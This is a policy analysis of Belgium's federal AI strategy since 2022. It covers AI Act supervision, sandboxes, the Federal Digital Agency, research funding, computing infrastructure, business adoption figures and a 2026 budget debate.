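The AI Act gave Belgium obligations with deadlines set by the EU. By August 2025, every member state had to designate authorities to supervise the market, including one as the central contact point. These authorities check whether AI systems on sale comply with the rules and can act against those that do not. FPS Economy coordinated the preparations while the Belgian authorities were still assigning these roles.

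In her policy statement of 13 March 2025 (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, *Exposé d'orientation politique*, 2025), Matz announced that the new federal government would give the telecoms regulator BIPT the powers of control and coordination under the AI Act. BIPT would have the same role for the EU's rules on data sharing and on building fast networks. She and the economy minister would ask BIPT to prepare for its work as central market supervisor.

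BIPT was a sensible candidate. It already coordinates Belgium's application of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, and has to work with the media regulators of the three communities to do so. Matz expected this to require considerable coordination within Belgium. But her statement on the AI Act was a declaration of intent. Less than five months before the deadline, BIPT still had to prepare and had not yet received the powers from the government.

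Many other countries were late. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-chairs its working group on the AI Act, told national parliamentarians in Brussels on 15 April 2026 that only eight member states had designated a central contact authority by March. He also warned that leaving supervision to the member states was risky. Under the EU's data protection law, some national authorities had far fewer resources than others, and enforcement was fragmented.

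The meeting was mainly about regulatory sandboxes, which the Belgian plan had promised and the AI Act later made an EU obligation. The original version of the Act required every country to have at least one operating by August 2026. Separate rules allow companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox.

In *Échange interparlementaire*, Keuten (2026) reports the harsh criticism of his own country that he made as Belgium's representative at the meeting. He said that policymakers used the term "regulatory sandboxes" mainly to make their announcements sound exciting, and that Belgian politicians mostly promised to look into sandboxes while tangible results were slow to appear. Keuten sits for the opposition party Vlaams Belang, so criticism of the government is to be expected from him. His remarks cover progress only up to April 2026.

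The government's policy statement, published by the Chambre des représentants de Belgique, gives his complaint some support. In it, Matz wrote only of "the possibility" of developing test zones without rules, where new technologies could be tried freely but with legal certainty. The cabinet had promised a framework two and a half years earlier. Such zones also differ somewhat from sandboxes under the AI Act, which come with a supervisor and conditions. Belgium can relax its own rules in a test zone, but it cannot exempt a company from an EU regulation unless that regulation allows it.

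The delay causes practical problems, especially for small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to work out whether its product counts as high-risk, but a start-up would benefit more from being able to ask the regulator during development, which a sandbox should allow. Matz did promise small firms support in complying with the AI Act, but it remained unclear who would provide the support and how it would be funded.

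### A new government and an updated plan

The Convergence plan had lost its three political sponsors by the time Bart De Wever's government took office in February 2025. Matz became responsible for digital affairs, public administration and science policy. In her policy statement, she promised "a strategy for AI and new technologies". She also promised to develop AI4Belgium further, invest in international cooperation on standards and security, and build ethics into the design of systems, but she did not list carrying out the Convergence plan among these actions.

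For the administration, she wanted virtual assistants to answer questions from citizens and companies, and a tool to estimate from a public tender's specifications how likely it was to succeed. She wrote that AI would help civil servants without replacing them. FPS BOSA would strengthen its AI expertise and make it available to all federal services.

In February 2026 Matz mentioned an update to the plan, but the French text published by BOSA is unclear about whether the nine priorities she cited belong to the update or to the plan itself. She gave no date for the update, described none of the priorities and mentioned no budget. A month later the ministry's page on the plan still listed the original nine objectives. Her remark therefore shows that the government had not abandoned the plan, but it is weak evidence that the content had changed.

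Critics outside the government mainly complained of a lack of direction. Agoria, which was campaigning for a new strategy, conceded that the federal government had taken some positive measures, but expected Europe's AI champions to emerge in Paris, Berlin or Helsinki, according to Solutions Magazine. The OECD made the narrower and better-documented criticism that Belgium had no unified national roadmap for AI in health care, so the regions were implementing it in a fragmented way. Two years earlier, the federal government had declared that Belgium could become the European centre for AI in health.

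### The Federal Digital Agency

Matz proposed a central structure to address fragmentation within the federal administration. In her policy note of 24 April 2025, Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Note de politique générale* (2025), she wrote that digitalisation needed central coordination because it affected every department. FPS BOSA would draft a digital strategy for the whole federal government and submit it to the Council of Ministers. Under the previous month's policy statement, every digital initiative would have to fit this strategy, or the service responsible would have to explain why it did not.

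The central structure took shape on 10 July 2026, when the Council of Ministers approved the direction for a Federal Digital Agency within FPS BOSA. The government wanted to manage shared digital needs more coherently and efficiently, according to news.belgium.be's *Création de l'Agence fédérale digitale* (2026). A Digital Strategic Board and a Digital Strategic Office will govern the agency. Its work has seven pillars:

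- governance, strategy and steering;
- the common digital foundation;
- digital components;
- cybersecurity;
- bringing IT staff in-house;
- data;
- innovation and artificial intelligence.

The AI pillar will start in a later phase. The cabinet authorised Matz to begin with the two governing bodies and the common foundation. She must also produce an implementation plan, an organisation chart, a funding model and an estimate of the staff and money needed for the later phases. The ministers had seen a cost-benefit analysis for the whole agency, but in July 2026 the AI pillar had neither a team nor a budget of its own.

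The agency could still help carry out the Convergence plan, which does not assign its lines of action to particular ministries. Someone therefore has to persuade the federal services to act on them, and an agency with a strategic board may be better placed to do so than a committee that meets three times a year. However, its authority will be limited, as the government stressed that each federal service would remain responsible for its core tasks and for carrying out its own policies. The agency is also purely federal, so it does nothing to bring the regional AI plans closer together.

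In 2022 the government wanted the Orientation Committee to be the single federal contact point for AI. Since then it has added an ethics committee, chosen BIPT to supervise the AI Act and decided to create two more governing bodies for digital policy. These bodies have different tasks, and most are easy to justify individually. But when the government announced the agency, it did not explain how the agency's board would work with the Orientation Committee or which of the two would set AI priorities.

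## Research money, computing power and business use since 2022

The Convergence plan came without a budget. Committees and charters require little more than staff time, but the promised research grants, start-up capital and supercomputers depended on what money the ministries, the regions and the EU could find later.

### The AI Fund

FPS BOSA pays for applied research through an AI Fund. According to *AI Fund* (2025), an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, the fund dates from 2022 and supports projects in the plan's priority fields, including health and cybersecurity. Researchers compete for the grants, and the winners also receive technical guidance. The plan does not mention this fund. The plan's lines of action on research include more AI funding at BELSPO, a study of tax measures, and support for research into how AI affects individuals and society.

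The fund's EUR 3 million a year was probably not new money. Katrien Houtmeyers suspected this in the Chamber in 2022, and the OECD reported the same annual amount after its 2024 survey. The sum is also small, as Flanders spends more than ten times as much each year on its AI plan. In Brussels, Innoviris announced EUR 7.3 million for 46 AI projects at once. Forty generative AI projects shared EUR 2 million of this, which leaves an average of almost EUR 900,000 for each of the other six. The federal fund could pay for about three projects of that size a year.

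The catalogue entry does not list the projects that have received grants. BOSA's *Protocolakkoord* (2023), the ministry's model grant agreement for a 2023 call for AI projects, gives the payment rules. It does not use the name "AI Fund", but its ministry, subject and dates match the fund's. Researchers received a quarter of the grant on signing. They could claim up to another quarter in each of the next two years, once officials had accepted their receipts, and the balance at the end. If their accepted costs came to less than the 75 per cent already paid, they had to return the difference.

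The 2023 call covered work from October 2023 to October 2026. The researchers keep the intellectual property, while the government may translate and publish their reports. Each project had to deliver an article, another scientific contribution or a final report by 15 November 2026, four years after the cabinet approved the plan. A report is a modest requirement for a fund that supports applied research, because it shows that the researchers did the work but not that a hospital or a ministry can use the result.

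### Does AIDE belong to the fund?

The cybersecurity project AIDE, which UCLouvain's *AIDE* describes as federal, probably received its money from the same source. Its researchers are building a platform for federated learning, which lets several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, which a central system then combines. This suits cybersecurity, where a company may want to learn from attacks on others without showing them its own network logs. The researchers also study how to defend against attackers who use AI.

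The evidence for the link to the fund is circumstantial. UCLouvain planned a first phase for 2022 and 2023, based on the dates in a "call for projects", and a second phase from 2023 to 2025 if another call allowed it. These dates fit a fund that started in 2022 and a ministry call issued in 2023. Cybersecurity is also one of the fund's priorities. But UCLouvain does not name the funder, and BELSPO also finances federal research.

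AIDE's federal grant supports a team of four partners, with UCLouvain and the research centre CETIC on the French-speaking side, and KU Leuven and imec's laboratory at Ghent University on the Dutch-speaking side. Each region mainly funds institutions on its own territory, so without federal money a team like this would need several regional grants that happen to coincide.

The project started late, with nine months left in a phase planned for two years. According to UCLouvain, the partners held their kick-off meeting and signed the consortium agreement on 27 March 2023. The early output it lists includes a workshop paper on why image classifiers trained to resist manipulation can still fail, and master's theses on recording realistic attacks and detecting intrusions in real time. These results are normal for a young research project, but they do not yet show that the shared platform works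 outside the laboratory.

### The Deep Tech fund

The SFPI had recommended EUR 75 million for a Deep Tech fund, 25 times the AI Fund's annual budget. However, the AI Fund gives money away, whereas an investment company buys shares and hopes to get its money back. The federal government hoped the Deep Tech fund would turn university research into companies that stayed in Belgium, although a minority of its investments could go to neighbouring countries.

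The government had promised only to stimulate such investment, so the SFPI could have set up a smaller fund, or none, without breaking any commitment in the Convergence plan. Readers can check what the SFPI did with the recommendation in its accounts, rather than in FPS BOSA's AI budget.

Whatever the SFPI decided, Belgium still had the problem the fund was meant to solve. The European Commission found in its *Digital Decade 2025 country reports* (2025) that venture capital was declining relative to the size of the economy and that investment was inconsistent. Fast-growing companies provided 4.5 per cent of jobs, compared with an EU average of 12.2 per cent. The country had seven unicorns (start-ups worth at least $1 billion), the same as a year earlier, and aimed for fourteen by 2030. Belgian companies spend heavily on research, so the weakness is in turning the results into larger firms,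 as the government had argued in 2022.

### The failed bid for an AI Factory

The plan called for a competitive national and European AI infrastructure. Belgium already had a share in LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The federal government and the three regions contributed EUR 15.5 million, according to the OECD: EUR 5 million each from the federal government and Wallonia, EUR 3.5 million from Flanders and EUR 2 million from Brussels. In return, Belgian researchers received computing time.

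In the summer of 2025 Matz applied, with the regions' support, for Belgium to host an AI Factory, the EU's name for a supercomputer designed for AI together with experts who help companies and researchers use it. The bid proposed one site on each side of the language border, in Zellik, near Brussels, and in Charleroi, where the research centre Cenaero already runs a supercomputer. Imec and Cenaero worked together on the technical plans. The project would have cost about EUR 80 million, with the EU paying half, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium applies for European AI factory*.

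The EU rejected the bid that October. It chose projects in the Czech Republic, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, in addition to thirteen earlier ones, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium misses out on European support for AI Factory*. The choice of two interconnected sites does not by itself explain the decision, though it may have made the proposal more expensive or complicated. Jeroen Van Lysebettens, a Green member of the Chamber, later asked Matz about the EU's reasons so that Belgium could learn from them. She replied that she had already dealt with the subject at length in committee.

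### The AI Factory Antenna

Matz had also submitted a successful bid for a cheaper alternative, an AI Factory Antenna. An Antenna gives local users access to supercomputers in other countries and helps them use the machines, but it has no large new computer of its own. *Belgium Positions Itself at the Heart of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on the foreign ministry's Focus on Belgium website, obscured this difference by announcing a "large-scale" AI factory in Belgium.

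The project runs from 1 March 2026 to 28 February 2029 and has a budget of EUR 10 million, according to ELIXIR Belgium's *Belgian AI Factory Antenna*. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, pays half, and the Belgian federal and regional governments pay the rest. Imec coordinates the work. Users can use the LUMI supercomputer and Germany's JUPITER, which is among the most powerful in Europe.

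Belgian companies can rent computing power from commercial cloud providers, so the Antenna's value depends largely on the help that comes with the machines. *Belgium joins the network of AI Factories and AI Factory Antennas* (Poelmans, 2025) describes a single service desk with one catalogue for the whole country. A small medical software firm, for instance, could get help preparing its data, adapting its program to a supercomputer and training its staff, as well as advice on funding and complying with the law. Researchers and public services can use the same desk.

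The Antenna has five main fields: defence and security, health and life sciences, manufacturing and robotics, space and aeronautics, and digital public services. The Convergence plan has separate chapters on health, public services, mobility and the environment, but the Antenna includes the last two only in a longer list of other domains.

The consortium's 23 members include six federal institutions, among them FPS BOSA, FPS Economy and BELSPO. Poelmans lists eight members under Flanders, nine under Wallonia and three under Brussels. With the federal institutions, the total is 26 because the research centre Sirris and the two free universities of Brussels each appear under two regions.

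The Antenna is a better test of convergence than the Orientation Committee, where the regions may only observe, because the governments share its cost and a Flemish research centre coordinates federal ministries and Walloon universities. Each partner might still look after its usual clients first, or a firm in Liège might find that the right expert works in Leuven and has no time. If the budget were divided equally, each partner would have about EUR 145,000 a year, enough for one or two specialists. By 2029, it should be possible to judge whether the single desk works from the number of users in each region and how many of them had never used a supercomputer before.

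The Antenna does not fulfil the plan's promise of more computing and storage in Belgium, which was meant to keep data in the country. Users of LUMI and JUPITER send their data abroad, though the data stay within the EU and under its data protection law. The rejected AI Factory would have come closer to the government's aim.

Work on the plan's cloud and data promises has also been slow. In 2024 the OECD listed a cloud plan for federal institutions and a federal data strategy as under development. In February 2026 Matz was still examining options for a federal cloud strategy. She was also working on a national data strategy, with a task force of federal and regional officials and a federal chief data officer to keep the policy consistent.

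### Health, mobility, the environment and training

The health data agency is the clearest result in health care. Parliament created it by a law of 14 March 2023, less than five months after the cabinet approved the plan, so preparations must already have been well advanced. The plan mentions the agency only as an example of why data sharing matters, and none of the seventy lines of action calls for its creation. The agency can still support several of them, because developers of medical AI need a lawful way to reuse patient data.

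The government had also promised to make it easier for patients to see their own data. Belgium had the maximum score of 100 for online access to health records in both 2023 and 2024, when the EU average was 82.7, according to the European Commission. The score measures what patients can see, not whether hospitals use the standard vocabularies that the government wanted for AI or whether anyone has tested AI tools in randomised trials.

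For mobility, the federal data strategy matters most, because the government had blamed poor access to data for the slow progress of AI in transport. FPS Economy coordinates the strategy, which also covers energy, manufacturing and health. It could help fulfil the plan's promise to make better use of mobility data. The national vision for combining trains, buses and shared bicycles in one service is separate and needs the regions' agreement.

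The government had two environmental aims: to use AI to reduce pollution and to limit the resources that AI consumes. The OECD's examples of the first include two projects on sustainable energy systems, REASSURE and DESTILL, and the use of AI to predict when renewable energy installations need maintenance. On the second, Van Lysebettens asked Matz in February 2026 how she would measure the energy and water used by AI in the administration, and when a system's benefits would justify higher consumption. Matz's recorded answers address neither question. Without such measurements, the government cannot know whether it has kept its promise that AI would not increase the country's ecological footprint.

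Federal training programmes tend to teach general digital skills. Since 2016, FPS BOSA has financed projects for socially vulnerable young people and adults through the Digital Belgium Skills Fund. It opened another round in August 2023 (*Le Digital Belgium Skills Fund est à la recherche de nouveaux projets*, BOSA, 2023). The fund is useful but predates the Convergence plan by six years. A newer federal programme, Connectoo, has trained more than 3,300 officials to help citizens who struggle with online procedures. Neither is the large retraining programme the government had in mind for workers whose jobs AI would change.

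Belgium also remains short of information technology specialists. According to the European Commission, they made up 5.7 per cent of the workforce in 2024, while Belgium had planned for 7.1 per cent that year and 10 per cent by 2030. The figure includes specialists who don't work on AI, but companies need them to introduce AI, and the government had named the lack of skills as the main obstacle for Belgian firms.

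### Why more companies use AI

The rise in business use looks like the plan's greatest success. In 2025, 34.54 per cent of Belgian firms used some form of AI, according to Belga News Agency, and Belgium ranked among the top five EU countries. The table combines this figure with the European Commission's figures for 2023 and 2024 and Eurostat's for 2021.

| Year | Belgian companies using AI | EU average |
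|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 10% | about 8% |
| 2023 | 13.8% | about 8% |
| 2024 | 24.7% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 34.5% | 20.0% |

In the official series, business use of AI grew two and a half times in two years. The government's 2022 estimate of 20 to 25 per cent was at least twice Eurostat's figure for 2021, so it is not a suitable baseline for the latest result. Measured from that estimate, business use would appear to have grown by only about half in three years.

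Business use of AI in the EU as a whole also grew about two and a half times between 2023 and 2025. Belgium started from a higher level and so gained more percentage points, but its growth rate was not unusual. A cause common to Europe must explain most of the increase, and generative AI is the most likely one. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the Belgian cabinet approved the plan, which does not mention generative AI. Analysing text and producing written or spoken content are now among the most common uses of AI in Belgian companies.

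The government had expected much slower growth. Belgium's roadmap for the EU's Digital Decade programme set targets of 15 per cent of companies using AI by 2024 and 75 per cent by 2030. The actual share in 2024 was almost 25 per cent. Officials did not foresee this increase even though they knew which support measures they had planned, so it is hard to credit those measures with it. To reach the 2030 target, the share would have to rise by about eight points a year from its 2025 level, slightly less than it rose between 2024 and 2025.

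Federal policy may still have helped some firms. Measuring how much would require comparing firms that received advice or training with similar firms that did not. Regional schemes such as Start IA would complicate the comparison, because a Walloon firm in one of them may have taken part in federal ones too.

Over 76 per cent of large companies use AI, compared with just over 28 per cent of small ones. The average is much closer to the second figure because most companies are small. In 2022 the government said the gap between large and small companies was wider in Belgium than elsewhere in Europe. The survey counts a company that uses one tool to draft marketing texts the same way as one that has rebuilt its production around AI, so it measures how widely companies use AI but not how much they gain from it.

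### The budget debate of February 2026

The Chamber's economics committee discussed Matz's 2026 budget on 25 February. Michael Freilich, whose party, the N-VA, leads the government, said the minister had set ambitious goals but her budgets did not differ fundamentally from those of earlier years, according to the rapporteur, Prévot (2026), in *Avis sur la section 06*. Freilich asked whether she had costed all the measures and whether the money would be enough. He also wanted an estimate of how many jobs in the administration AI could save.

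Van Lysebettens argued that Matz was trying to combine three incompatible aims: high digital ambitions, fewer outside consultants and savings on civil servants. He wanted the government to hire more of its own specialists.

Matz did not directly answer Freilich's question about the budget. She acknowledged that resources for AI were limited while demand was "exploding", and proposed combining the AI observatory and the AI lab in a centre of excellence so that the administration could share its expertise. She repeated that AI should not replace civil servants, and gave no estimate of jobs saved. On new staff, she referred to the plans for the Federal Digital Agency.

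She reported more progress on measures that cost little. More than forty public services had signed the voluntary charter on responsible AI, and the government had run an information campaign about the AI Act for entrepreneurs. She expected to launch the Antenna in April. The committee endorsed her budget by nine votes to four, and Freilich voted in favour.
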